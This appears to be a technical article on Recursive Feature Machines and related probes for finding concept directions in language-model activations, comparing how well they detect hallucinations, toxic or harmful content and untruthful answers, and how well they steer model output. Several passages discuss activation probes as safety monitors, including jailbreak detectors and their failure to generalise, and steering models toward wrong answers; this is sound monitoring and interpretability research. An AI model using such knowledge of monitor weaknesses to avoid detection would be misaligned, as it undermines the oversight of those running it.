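To see whether ordinary networks collapse in the same way, Beaglehole and colleagues split each layer into two parts. With $W = USV^\top$, the first part, $SV^\top$, stretches the activations along particular directions, and the second applies the rotation $U$ and the nonlinear function. The rotation can't change the ratio of spreads, so any collapse must come from the stretching or the nonlinear function. In fully connected, VGG and ResNet networks with small starting weights, most of the collapse came from the stretching.

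The NFM contains exactly these directions and stretching factors. The connection to the AGOP is less direct because it relies on the NFA. The average correlation between the NFM and the AGOP was 0.74 for both the ResNet on CIFAR-10 and the fully connected network on MNIST. That is far above the 0.04 or so expected from unrelated random directions in layers of this width, but the weights could still differ from the AGOP in ways that affect collapse.

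In these networks, examples of the same class moved closer together throughout the layers, but the class averages reached equal angles only in the last layer. Earlier studies had found equal angles in deeper parts of networks that started from large weights, for which the NFA is less reliable. The AGOP may therefore explain the shrinking spread within classes better than it explains the angles between class averages.

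Other work derives collapse without the AGOP. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) shows that, in a model of very wide networks, the spread within classes becomes small when the gradient of the training objective is nearly zero. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) proves a weaker form of collapse for two-layer networks on a restricted type of data. The examples of each class end up in the same direction but may have different lengths.

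Neural collapse may also be related to grokking. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) explains late generalisation through the spread within classes, which can change on a different schedule from the training loss.

### Replacing the AGOP with FACT

If RFM's success on these tasks showed that networks learn through the AGOP, a different formula should do worse in its place. Boix-Adsera and colleagues tried this with FACT, their exact formula for the weights of a converged network. They kept the rest of RFM unchanged and updated the matrix with

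$$M = \bigl(F F^\top\bigr)^{1/2},$$

where $F$ is the matrix given by FACT. (This makes $M$ symmetric, which $F$ itself may not be before convergence.) A second version averages the update with the previous matrix to make it more stable.

On 120 of the tabular datasets from the original RFM study, the choice of formula made almost no difference:

| Update | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| FACT | 85.22% |
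| FACT, averaged with the previous matrix | 84.99% |
| AGOP | 85.10% |
| None (Laplace kernel) | 83.71% |

They also compared the two updates on sparse parity, in which the answer depends on whether the product of a few inputs is positive or negative. Each example had 50 inputs, of which two, three or four determined the answer. Both updates found the relevant inputs and produced very similar matrices. With four relevant inputs and 25,000 examples, half the number in the main test, the FACT version improved suddenly after a delay, much as networks do. On this task it became unstable if it kept running after finding the solution, so it needs a rule for when to stop.

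Both updates also grokked addition modulo 61, reaching 100% test accuracy after training on half of the pairs. They produced different block-circulant matrices from the same training pairs, which agrees with the finding that random circulant blocks are good enough.

Grokking in RFM shows that repeatedly reweighting the inputs by the AGOP is sufficient for the effect. It doesn't show that networks compute anything like the AGOP, since FACT produces the same effect and a random circulant matrix removes the need to learn features. The similar matrices in networks are also weak evidence for a particular update, because the task favours block-circulant solutions.

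Finding out which formula networks follow requires comparing both with the networks' weights on data where the formulas give different results. In the example that Boix-Adsera and colleagues built around rare inputs, the weights matched FACT and were nearly unrelated to the AGOP. On modular arithmetic and ordinary tables, the two updates behave so similarly that the success of one is not evidence against the other.

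## How is a concept direction extracted from a large language model?

Daniel Beaglehole, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, Enric Boix-Adserà and Mikhail Belkin run RFM on the activations of language models. They described the procedure in a February 2025 preprint, and MIT News reported its publication in *Science* on 19 February 2026. The procedure takes a named concept, such as a fear of marriage, and returns a unit vector for each block of the model.

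A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which brings each token information from the tokens before it, and a small fully connected network. Every token has its own list of activations after each block. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that the team used in many of its experiments, has 32 blocks and 4,096 activations per token after each block.

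### Labelled prompts

The first step is to write prompts with and without the concept. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) describes how to do this for personalities, moods and fears. Each prompt asks the model for its thoughts on one of 400 general statements, such as "Money can't buy happiness". For the fear of marriage, for example, half of the prompts begin with an instruction to personify someone who is afraid of marriage, and get the label 1. The other half have no such instruction and get the label 0.

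Other concepts need different prompts. To separate Isaac Newton from the American football player Cam Newton, Beaglehole and colleagues took sentences from the two men's Wikipedia articles and wrote prompts asking whether each sentence was about Isaac. Labels can also take values other than 0 and 1. For sentiment, they used Amazon reviews of appliances, with the reviewers' ratings from 1 to 5 as labels.

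The probe learns whatever separates the two groups of prompts, which may include more than the concept. In the marriage example, only the positive prompts contain a role-playing instruction, which also adds to their length. Part of the resulting direction could therefore represent role-playing rather than the fear. The team's prompts for honesty are better controlled. Both groups contain an instruction to pretend to be a person making statements about the world, and they differ only in the word "honest" or "untruthful".

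### From activations to a vector

The researchers then run each prompt through the model once and record the activations of a single token at every block. They choose a token at or near the end because attention gives each token information only from itself and earlier tokens, so an early token's activations can't reflect the rest of the prompt. Llama's chat format ends every prompt with the same four tokens: a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break. According to Davarmanesh and colleagues, the original experiments on fears and personalities used the third of these, which is the second-to-last token of the prompt. The choice of token can make a large difference to steering.

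Each block now has its own small dataset, with one activation vector and one label per prompt. The remaining steps are:

1. Train an RFM on each block's dataset to predict the label from the activations.
2. Compute the AGOP of the final kernel machine and take its top eigenvector $v_\ell$, where $\ell$ is the number of the block.
3. Compute the dot product of $v_\ell$ with every prompt's activations. If these numbers correlate negatively with the labels, replace $v_\ell$ with $-v_\ell$.
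4. To detect the concept, feed the dot products from all the blocks into one final predictor.

In the first version of the preprint, the RFMs run for eight rounds, and the researchers hold out a fifth of the training prompts, up to 256, to choose the bandwidth and the ridge term. The predictors have no constant term at this stage, because including one gave vectors that steered less well.

Step 3 is necessary because the sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary. If $v$ is an eigenvector, so is $-v$, and software may return either one. A detector can compensate for a wrong sign by giving the dot product a negative weight, but steering with the wrong sign would push the model away from the concept.

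The final predictor may be linear or another RFM, and Beaglehole and colleagues fit it on validation prompts not used to train the block-level RFMs. This matters because a kernel machine can fit its training labels almost exactly, so a block's RFM may separate the training prompts much better than new ones. The final predictor can also take more than one number per block. For most detection tasks with an RFM as the final predictor, they kept the top two eigenvectors from each block, which gives 64 numbers for a model with 32 blocks. For a task with six classes, they kept six per block.

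### Data and computing

UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* reports that the procedure needs fewer than 500 training samples and less than a minute on a single A100, a data-centre graphics card. That is plausible for a model of this size. With 400 prompts, the kernel matrix has only 160,000 entries. Averaging the outer products takes about 6.7 billion multiplications per block and round, or 1.7 trillion for 32 blocks and eight rounds. An A100 should do this in about a second for one choice of bandwidth and ridge term.

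The figure of 500 applies to finding a direction and steering with it, but the detectors often used more data. For TruthGen, a collection of truthful and untruthful answers, the team trained on 2,000 examples and validated on another 1,500. For one dataset of hallucinations, they trained on 7,000. Larger models also need more hardware. The experiments on the 70-billion-parameter Llama ran on two to three nodes with about 100 gigabytes of memory each.

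The method requires reading the model's activations, which the public interfaces of commercial models don't allow. According to UC San Diego, the team did not test the method on closed models.

### The gradients belong to the probe

This procedure computes the AGOP of the kernel machine, which is a probe, so the gradients measure how the predicted label changes with the activations. The language model only has to run forward passes on the prompts, without backpropagation.

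This is a real departure from the tests of the Neural Feature Ansatz. There, the predictor at layer $i$ was the rest of the network, so the AGOP ranked directions by their effect on the network's own output. The two matrices can disagree completely. Suppose a block has two activations, $h_1$ tells whether a prompt is deceptive, and the later blocks ignore $h_1$ and output $5h_2$. The best probe for deception is $f = h_1$. Then

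$$G_{\text{probe}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad G_{\text{model}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ 0 & 25\end{pmatrix}.$$

The probe's top eigenvector is the one direction that doesn't affect what the model does. So even if the ansatz held perfectly in every layer of a language model, the weights might not amplify the probe's directions.

Descriptions of the method don't always distinguish the predictor's gradients from those of the model being studied. *Steering Autoregressive Music Generation with Recursive Feature Machines* (2025) applied the method to MusicGen, a model that generates music from text, to find directions for notes, chords and tempo. The paper's method section defines the gradients on a predictor trained on MusicGen's activations, as in the original procedure, but its abstract describes RFMs as analysing "a model's internal gradients", which sounds like backpropagation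 through MusicGen.

One reason to use a probe is that a language model usually has no output that corresponds to a concept. The model produces a score for every possible next token, but no single score for "afraid of marriage" that could be differentiated. A probe trained on labeled examples of the concept provides such a score.

### Four simpler estimators

Davarmanesh and colleagues compare RFM with four older, simpler methods. Let $a_i$ be the activation vector of prompt $i$ at a given block and $y_i$ its label, 0 or 1. There are $n_1$ positive prompts with mean activation $\mu_1$ and $n_0$ negative prompts with mean activation $\mu_0$. For every method, the researchers scale the resulting vector to length one and set its sign by correlation.

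Difference in means is the average shift in activations between the two groups:

$$\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0 .$$

Principal component analysis can also work on differences. It pairs each positive prompt with a negative one, subtracts to get $d_j = a_j^{+} - a_j^{-}$ for each of the $m$ pairs, and takes the top eigenvector of

$$C = \frac1m \sum_{j=1}^{m} d_j d_j^\top .$$

Beaglehole and colleagues first multiply each difference by a random sign. Without the random signs, the mean difference is $\delta$, which is what they are looking for, and ordinary principal component analysis would remove it by subtracting the mean.

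The pairing matters more than it seems to. Davarmanesh and colleagues pair prompts at random, and then $C$ is on average

$$\delta\delta^\top + \Sigma_1 + \Sigma_0 ,$$

where $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_0$ are the covariance matrices within each group. If the concept shifts one activation by 1 while an irrelevant activation has a variance of 4 in both groups, $C$ has the entries 1 and 8 on its diagonal, and the top eigenvector is the irrelevant activation. Pairing each prompt with an otherwise identical one would cancel much of that variation.

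Linear regression with a ridge term chooses the weights

$$w = \bigl(A^\top A + \lambda I\bigr)^{-1} A^\top y ,$$

where the rows of $A$ are the activation vectors. It is closely related to the difference in means. After subtracting the overall mean from the activations, $A^\top y$ equals $\tfrac{n_1n_0}{n}\,\delta$, so $w$ is proportional to $(A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1}\delta$. A very large $\lambda$ gives back $\delta$. A small one turns the vector away from directions in which the activations vary a lot for other reasons. For example, if $\delta = (1,1)$ and the two activations have variances of 1 and 4 within each group, regression with $\lambda=0$ gives a multiple of $(1, 0.25)$, which is 31 degrees from $\delta$. The regression direction is better for prediction, while $\delta$ is how far the prompts actually moved the activations.

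Logistic regression models the probability that the concept is present,

$$p(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w^\top a}} ,$$

and chooses $w$ to maximise $\sum_i \bigl[y_i\log p(a_i) + (1-y_i)\log(1-p(a_i))\bigr]$, usually with a penalty on large weights. The concept vector is again $w$.

Linear and logistic regression, like RFM, give a direction that is the top eigenvector of the predictor's AGOP. The gradient of $w^\top a$ is $w$, and the gradient of $p(a)$ is $p(a)(1-p(a))\,w$, so in both cases the AGOP is a multiple of $ww^\top$ and its top eigenvector is $w$, up to sign. The gradient of a kernel machine, which RFM uses instead, can change direction from prompt to prompt, so its AGOP can have several nonzero eigenvalues. RFM and linear regression accept graded labels, such as the ratings from 1 to 5, whereas difference in means, the paired analysis and ordinary logistic regression need two groups.

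### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns directions without any labels. It is a network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of learned directions,

$$a \approx \sum_j s_j d_j ,$$

in which most of the coefficients $s_j$ are zero for any one input. The directions $d_j$ can then serve as steering vectors.

*The Eiffel Tower Llama* explains that these directions come without names. Researchers have to work out what each one stands for by looking at the prompts on which its coefficient is largest or the output tokens it makes more likely. This is tedious by hand, so they often ask a language model to propose the names.

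RFM and the four estimators above find a direction for a concept the researcher has already chosen, whereas an SAE produces many directions that the researcher then tries to match to concepts. An SAE can therefore reveal a concept that nobody had thought to label, but it may have no direction for the one the researcher wants. *AxBench* (2025) tested methods on concepts chosen in advance, starting from written descriptions of the concepts and labelled text from a language model. Simple supervised baselines did better than SAEs.

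### A concept with two sides

A nonlinear probe is most clearly useful when the positive examples lie on both sides of the negative ones. Suppose one activation $a$ represents the model's opinion of a proposal, from $-2$ for strongly against to $+2$ for strongly in favour, and the concept is "has a strong opinion". The concept is present when $a$ is $-2$ or $+2$ and absent when $a$ is 0. Half of the prompts are positive examples, split evenly between $-2$ and $+2$.

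The positive and negative prompts both have a mean of 0, so the difference in means is zero. The average of $a\,y$ is also zero, so the slope of a linear regression is zero. Logistic regression fails for the same reason.

The function $f(a) = a^2/4$ gives the right label for every prompt. Its gradient is $a/2$:

| Activation | Label | Share of prompts | $f(a)$ | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-2$ | 1 | 25% | 1 | $-1$ |
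| $0$ | 0 | 50% | 0 | $0$ |
| $+2$ | 1 | 25% | 1 | $+1$ |

The AGOP's diagonal entry for this activation is the mean squared gradient, $0.25 + 0 + 0.25 = 0.5$. If $f$ ignores all the other activations, every other entry is zero and the top eigenvector is the opinion axis. A kernel machine fitted to one prompt of each kind, with a Laplace kernel of bandwidth 2 and no ridge term, shows the same pattern. Its slopes are about $-0.08$, 0 and $0.08$ when each prompt's own contribution is left out.

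Principal component analysis of the differences can also find the axis here, because the differences along it are all $-2$ or $+2$ and their mean square is 4. But it would pick out an irrelevant activation instead if that activation's differences had a larger mean square.

The correlation between $a$ and the label is zero, so with a finite sample the sign rule in step 3 would give a sign that depends on chance. Neither sign is right in this example. Adding 2 to $a$ makes a neutral opinion strongly favourable, but it makes a strongly opposed opinion neutral, which removes the concept. A linear final predictor couldn't use the dot product either, because both high and low values count as positive, but another RFM could learn this pattern.

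RFM seems unlikely to find such an axis among 4,096 activations with 400 prompts. A two-sided concept has no linear part, and in the theory of Zhu and colleagues, learning a quadratic part takes more examples than the square of the number of inputs. Real activations probably require far fewer examples, but a nonlinear probe that can represent a two-sided concept will not necessarily find it.

### Why one direction is often enough

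Prompts like those for the fear of marriage seldom produce a two-sided pattern. All the positive prompts contain the same instruction, which probably shifts their activations in a similar way. The class means then differ and the label is roughly a linear function of the activations, so RFM should find a direction similar to those from the simpler methods. In the steering tests of Davarmanesh and colleagues, difference in means came fairly close to RFM once both used well-chosen tokens.

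The shift varies in size. An instruction to fear snakes produces a larger shift when the question is about fears than when it is about the colour of the sky, although both prompts have the label 1. Davarmanesh and colleagues replace these labels with a measure of the token's attention to the instruction.

The architecture may also favour single directions. Each block starts by taking dot products with the activations, after some rescaling. The next block can therefore use a property that lies along one direction immediately, while a two-sided property needs a nonlinear step first. The model can do this step itself, since two ReLU neurons are enough to compute $|a|$ from $a$. A later block may then have an activation that is larger when the opinion is stronger. Because the procedure trains a probe at every block, it may find the concept at a block where it is already one-sided.

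With 4,096 activations and only 400 training prompts, a linear fit can be perfect on those prompts even if the direction it finds doesn't track the concept, so only accuracy on new prompts is evidence that it does.

Some concepts need more than one direction. Goodfire's *Manifold Steering* uses the days of the week, which language models arrange in a cycle. If the seven days lie evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the step from Monday to Tuesday is a different vector from the step from Thursday to Friday. Adding the Monday-to-Tuesday vector to Thursday gives a point outside the circle, 1.76 from its centre and in a direction between Wednesday and Thursday, instead of Friday. A fixed vector therefore can't represent "one day later", although a single direction can still separate one day from the other six.

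## Do these directions detect concepts better than simpler probes?

In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) tested RFM probes on seven detection tasks from six public datasets. They compared the probes with linear and logistic regression, using either the best single layer or all layers combined, and with language models that they asked for an answer. Their figures below come from the February 2025 preprint, not the later *Science* version.

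Four of the tasks concern hallucinations, which are false or made-up statements by a language model. The first HaluEval task is to detect whether the answer to a question is hallucinated. The second uses the directions learned from those questions to detect hallucinations in general responses. The FAVA task is to detect whether a text contains at least one hallucination. HaluEval-Wild contains user queries that tend to provoke hallucinations, and the task is to sort them into six categories. The other three datasets are AgentHarm and ToxicChat, for harmful and toxic content, and TruthGen, for untruthful answers. The activations came from Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and Google's Gemma-2-9B.

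### Accuracy and F1

Accuracy is the share of correct answers. It can be misleading when one answer is more common than the other, so the researchers also report F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} .$$

Precision, $P$, is the share of flagged texts that contain the concept. Recall, $R$, is the share of texts containing the concept that the detector flags. If 60 texts are toxic and a detector flags 40 texts, 30 of them toxic, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.6.

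On the FAVA dataset, Llama-3.1-8B had an accuracy of 54.3% when asked directly but an F1 of zero, so it did not correctly flag a single hallucination. If it answered "no" every time, 45.7% of the texts contain a hallucination, and a detector that always answers "yes" would get an F1 of 0.63. An F1 slightly above 0.6 on this dataset therefore does not by itself show that a detector can recognize hallucinations.

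These are the hallucination results for Llama-3.1-8B, with accuracies in per cent:

| Method | HaluEval, accuracy | HaluEval general, accuracy | FAVA, F1 | HaluEval-Wild, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFM, all layers | 93.8 ± 0.2 | 83.7 ± 0.2 | 0.652 ± 0.049 | 64.5 ± 6.1 |
| Linear regression, all layers | 92.9 ± 0.1 | 84.0 ± 0.4 | 0.620 ± 0.052 | 63.7 ± 8.6 |
| Logistic regression, all layers | 93.5 ± 0.2 | 81.8 ± 0.5 | 0.355 ± 0.058 | 66.7 ± 5.9 |
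| RFM, best layer | 91.6 ± 0.5 | 82.0 ± 0.3 | 0.614 ± 0.033 | 70.2 ± 5.3 |
| Linear regression, best layer | 92.0 ± 0.2 | 78.6 ± 0.2 | 0.603 ± 0.053 | 68.6 ± 5.7 |
| Logistic regression, best layer | 92.8 ± 0.2 | 71.0 ± 0.5 | 0.235 ± 0.064 | 67.9 ± 4.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, asked directly | 60.0 ± 0.7 | 76.8 ± 0.2 | 0.000 | 39.9 ± 6.1 |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 65.2 ± 0.7 | 65.2 ± 0.7 | 0.660 ± 0.039 | 46.2 ± 4.9 |

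In the rows for all layers, the same method trains the probe at each layer and the final predictor that combines them.

At least one of GPT-4o's two HaluEval scores is probably a copying mistake. Its accuracy, F1 and error bars are identical on both tasks, although Llama's accuracy differs by 17 points between them.

### Trained probes against untrained judges

On HaluEval, RFM beats GPT-4o by 28.6 points and logistic regression beats it by 28.3, so almost none of the gap is due to RFM. A more likely reason is that the probes were trained on thousands of labelled examples from the same dataset, while GPT-4o only got the question. A probe can learn what the dataset counts as a hallucination, and also any phrasing common to the dataset's wrong answers.

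On FAVA, RFM no longer has a clear lead over GPT-4o. GPT-4o's F1 is slightly higher, and its accuracy is slightly lower (66.9% against 68.4%), with error bars of three to four points.

The judge's score can also depend on the prompt. On AgentHarm, GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.127, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B got 0.575 when asked directly. GPT-4o probably isn't that much worse at recognising harmful requests. The prompt may have been a poor fit for GPT-4o, and if so, a better one would have closed much of the gap to the probes.

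The results on TruthGen are all close. Gemma had an F1 of 0.887 when asked directly, and the best probe on its activations had 0.888. GPT-4o had 0.899, between the best probe on the smaller Llama (0.890) and the best on the larger one (0.909). Beaglehole and colleagues note that GPT-4o may have an advantage here because earlier GPT models wrote many of the answers.

The fairest comparison in these experiments is with ToxicChat-T5-Large, a text classifier designed for the ToxicChat dataset. It scored an F1 of 0.772, compared with 0.754 for the best probe and 0.544 for GPT-4o. The other tasks have no comparable classifier. Beaglehole and colleagues conclude that language models know more than they tell. Their results show that many of these labels can be predicted from the activations, but a classifier trained on the text alone might do as well. Without one for each task, we can't tell how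 much the activations add.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models would probably be better judges, so the 28-point gap isn't a good basis for choosing between a probe and a current judge.

Other studies give better reasons to use probes, mainly that they need little extra computation. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared probes with separate classifiers trained to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Linear probes did as well as a separate classifier 2% of the monitored model's size, with almost no extra computation. Retraining only the monitored model's final layer produced a detector that outperformed separate classifiers a quarter of the model's size.

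*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that asking a model directly is a reasonable baseline if compute isn't limited, but that probes can do substantially better with enough training data. It recommends combining the two where there is enough compute, by prompting the model about the monitoring task and then probing its activations. The combination needed less training data than the alternatives and generalised well.

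### Many layers against one

Combining layers improved every type of probe on HaluEval, by 2.2 points for RFM, 0.9 for linear regression and 0.7 for logistic regression. Each gain was larger than the error bars. With a single layer, RFM was the least accurate of the three.

The linear probes gained much more than RFM on the general HaluEval task. Linear regression rose from 78.6% to 84.0% and logistic regression from 71.0% to 81.8%, while RFM gained 1.7 points. On ToxicChat with Llama-3.1-8B, RFM's F1 rose from 0.566 to 0.722.

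Combining layers can also reduce accuracy. On HaluEval-Wild, RFM's accuracy fell from 70.2% to 64.5%. The final predictor may have overfitted, because it had 192 inputs (six from each of 32 blocks) and only 550 training queries. The drop may also be due to chance, because it amounts to about three queries in a test set of 50.

The choice of final predictor also affects detection. On AgentHarm with Llama-3.1-8B, the best single-layer RFM had an F1 of 0.814. Using another RFM to combine all layers lowered the F1 to 0.689, while using linear regression gave 0.815.

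Two studies of other probes also support reading more of the network. *Detecting LLM Misbehaviors from the Inside Out*, a post by ffabffrasca, describes ACT-ViT, a network that reads a model's activations as one large array. It outperformed ordinary probes on several hallucination datasets across three language models. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) trained probes that select among tokens as well as layers, and found them competitive with much larger models built for safety and sentiment tasks. The RFM probes combine layers but read only one token of each prompt, so they may miss information that these methods use.

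### RFM against linear probes

Linear probes don't need the AGOP, so comparing RFM with them tests whether the AGOP improves detection. With all layers combined, RFM beat logistic regression on HaluEval by 0.3 points, and each score has an error bar of 0.2. Even if the difference is real, it amounts to three more correct answers in a thousand.

On FAVA, RFM's lead over linear regression in F1 (0.652 against 0.620) is well within the error. Its lead over logistic regression, which scored 0.355, is much larger, but their accuracies are only seven points apart, at 68.4% and 61.4%. Given that an estimated 45.7% of the texts contain hallucinations, logistic regression's F1 and accuracy imply that it caught only about a quarter of those texts, and that about three quarters of its flags were right. It flagged too few texts, and a lower threshold would probably raise its F1 considerably, since flagging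 every text would give 0.63.

RFM beat the simpler probes most clearly on the general HaluEval task with a single layer. It reached 82.0%, against 78.6% for linear regression and 71.0% for logistic regression, with error bars of half a point or less. This task reused directions learned from question answering, so RFM's directions may transfer better to other kinds of response. But combining layers removed most of RFM's advantage over linear regression. With linear regression as the final predictor, RFM's directions gave 84.6% and linear regression's gave 84.0%.

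The same pairing isolates the effect of the directions on the remaining datasets, because only the method that finds them changes. In each cell, the first F1 score is for directions from RFM and the second for directions from linear regression:

| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 0.815 / 0.798 | 0.847 / 0.825 | 0.788 / 0.725 |
| ToxicChat | 0.645 / 0.687 | 0.733 / 0.754 | 0.705 / 0.710 |
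| TruthGen | 0.890 / 0.884 | 0.905 / 0.906 | 0.888 / 0.885 |

RFM's directions are better for AgentHarm, worse for ToxicChat and about equal for TruthGen. On average over the nine pairs, they score 0.005 higher. The published scores for these three datasets have no error bars, so it isn't clear which of the smaller differences are real.

Beaglehole and colleagues emphasise that RFM was part of the winning probe on all four hallucination tasks with Llama-3.1-8B. If we include every combination they tried, it was also part of the best probe in seven of the nine cells above. Half of the eight combinations contained RFM, so by chance it would be in the best probe about half the time. Its better record suggests a small real advantage on some tasks. But the winning combination changed from task to task, so someone who has to choose one in advance can't expect to match the winner's score.

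Small differences are what one would expect if these concepts mostly shift the activations in one direction, which a linear probe can also find.

### AxBench

The RFM detection tests omit the simplest baseline, the difference in means. *AxBench*, a benchmark (ICML 2025), included this baseline when it compared detection and steering methods on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 models, but it did not test RFM.

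For its test data, *AxBench* had a language model write ordinary responses to instructions and other responses that included a given concept. It told the model not to copy words from the concept's description. Each method then scored new responses, and the benchmark measured the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which, unlike F1, doesn't depend on a threshold. AUROC is the probability that the method scores a randomly chosen response with the concept higher than a randomly chosen one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

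Difference in means was among the best methods for detection. Its score did not differ significantly from those of a linear probe and ReFT-r1, a method introduced with the benchmark that trains a single direction for both detection and steering. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were not competitive.

A bag-of-words classifier, which only counts the words in a response, had an AUROC of 0.914. So the vocabulary of the responses revealed their concepts, despite the instruction to avoid words from the description. No method could improve on this score by more than 0.086, which makes the benchmark poorly suited to measuring subtle differences between probes. It would be useful to know how well this classifier performs on HaluEval.

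For steering, *AxBench* found that prompting worked best, followed by finetuning and then the existing methods that act on activations. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the verdict on SAEs, reporting that they can steer better than simple baselines in tests on the larger Gemma-2 with material from Stack Exchange forums.

Results on detection disagree in a similar way. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* found that SAE-based probes outperformed probes on the raw activations when compute was limited. Both findings can be right, because a trained probe can combine many SAE directions instead of relying on a single one that matches the concept.

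### From synthetic stories to real text

Scherbakov and colleagues computed difference-in-means directions for 1,036 concept pairs from stories written by language models. To check whether the directions depended on the particular stories used, they left out one language, one genre or one of the two story-writing models, then tested the directions on the stories left out. The median AUROC was at least 0.993 in every case, so a more complicated probe could hardly do better on such stories.

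The researchers ran a harder test on real text. They took samples of 128,000 items from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots, and from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. For each concept, they ranked the texts by the cosine similarity between the activations and the concept's direction. They kept the top 128 candidates, did the same for its opposite, and asked another language model, gpt-oss-120b, whether the marked passages clearly expressed the concept.

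All 1,036 pairs had at least one confirmed example in each of the three model families. Depending on the family, 920 to 953 pairs had at least 64 in one of the two collections.

This shows that directions computed from synthetic stories carry over to natural text, at least for the texts that match them most strongly, but not how many examples they miss. A pair could also reach 64 confirmed examples with half of its candidates wrong. A random selection of texts would contain many examples of a common property such as formality, so a comparison with random texts would help. The pairs with the fewest confirmed examples were specialised ones, such as safe memory access versus memory errors, and behaviours related to adversarial attacks on safety. The low counts may be because these are rare in ordinary text, but a safety monitor would need to find them.

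### Tests on changed data

In use, a detector will have to classify texts unlike its training data. The general HaluEval task tests RFM on a mild difference of this kind, since its data comes from the same benchmark as the training data. The studies that tested larger differences used other probes.

*Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* tried to predict from Llama-3.1-8B's activations how the model would later behave. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.801 and was only 5.1 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome. The same activations predicted the prompt's domain almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. Probes trained on one domain and tested on another gave no improvement in five of six pairings. The probes had apparently learned to recognise the kinds of situation in which the behaviour was common. An RFM trained on the same labels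 could learn to do the same.

Filtering the training data can remove some shortcuts. *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* describes probes meant to recognise conversations in which a lot is at stake for the user. The researchers first trained a bag-of-words classifier on their synthetic conversations and removed those it was most confident about, so that a probe could not rely on words like "emergency". They then tested the probes on quite different kinds of real data, including medical transcripts and discussions of mental health. GPT-4o supplied the test labels, which agreed with human labels 86.7% of the time, while the human annotators agreed with each other 77.6% of the time. Differences of a point or two between probes would mean little with labels this uncertain.

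The best probes in that study were attention and softmax probes, which give some tokens more weight than others. Running RFM and the difference in means through the same procedure would be a much harder test of RFM than HaluEval, where logistic regression already gets 93.5% of the answers right.

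## How well do these directions steer a model's output?

Steering adds a multiple of the concept vector at each block. If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation vector of token $t$ after block $\ell$, and $v_\ell$ is the unit vector found at that block, the steered activations are

$$\tilde h_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell,t} + \epsilon\, v_\ell .$$

The same coefficient $\epsilon$ applies to every token and every steered block. A positive coefficient pushes the output towards the concept, and a negative one pushes it away. On Llama-3.1-8B, Beaglehole and colleagues steer blocks 2 to 32, skipping the first because steering it tends to make the coefficient hard to tune.

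A small coefficient can have a large total effect, because each block adds its result to the activations it receives, so an offset from one block carries over to the next. With $\epsilon = 0.6$ at 31 blocks, the offsets add up to a vector of length 18.6 if all the directions are the same, or 3.3 if they are at right angles. (This ignores how the blocks themselves respond to the offsets.)

The right coefficient also depends on the model. Davarmanesh and colleagues used values from 0.55 to 1 for Llama-3.1-8B but from 15 to 21 for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The concept vectors all have length one, so the gap is probably due to a difference in the size of the two models' activations.

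A coefficient that is too small leaves the model's output unchanged, and one that is too large makes the text incomplete or incoherent. The useful values lie in between, and for some targets there may be none. The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* measured this range by steering models of several sizes towards a wrong answer to a factual question and testing them on five simple Python problems. Smaller models were much easier to steer into the wrong answer, while the larger ones became incoherent before they gave it.

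### The 512 concepts

The *Science* study includes the largest test of RFM steering. The test covers 512 concepts in five classes of roughly 100 each: fears, moods, personas such as Albert Einstein, kinds of expert, and places someone loves.

For each concept, the researchers ask the steered model five questions written for the concept's class. For fears, one question is what the scariest thing in the world is. The researchers try several coefficients for each question, and GPT-4o judges whether each response shows the concept. A question counts as a success if at least one of its responses does. The concept's score is the share of its five questions that succeed.

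The published percentages are averages of these scores. Davarmanesh and colleagues interpret them as the share of concepts that the method steers successfully, but an average of 80% could mean either that steering works on every question for four fifths of the concepts or that it works on four out of five questions for every concept.

With the token used in the original study, RFM scored 49.3% on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 44.6% for logistic regression, 42.1% for difference in means, 40.9% for principal component analysis and 40.2% for linear regression. Scores varied far more between classes than between methods. RFM scored 99.0% on moods, 62.5% on personas, 54.7% on experts, 20.0% on places and 10.3% on fears.

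### Languages, code and combined concepts

Beaglehole and colleagues also steered models from one language to another. They found the vectors by prompting the model either to translate a text or to repeat it in the original language. When they added the Mandarin vectors, a model questioned in English answered in Mandarin. Steering translated sentences successfully with all five estimators, and GPT-4o gave the results similar average ratings. They also report that concept vectors transfer between human languages.

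The methods differed more clearly when steering between programming languages. The prompt asked the model to restate a Python program, and the steering vectors pushed it to write JavaScript instead. RFM got the highest ratings overall on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, while principal component analysis produced no valid translations. The researchers also ran 15 randomly chosen programs that GPT-4o had given the top rating. Fourteen worked and passed at least five test cases, and the other worked after they removed an extra curly brace.

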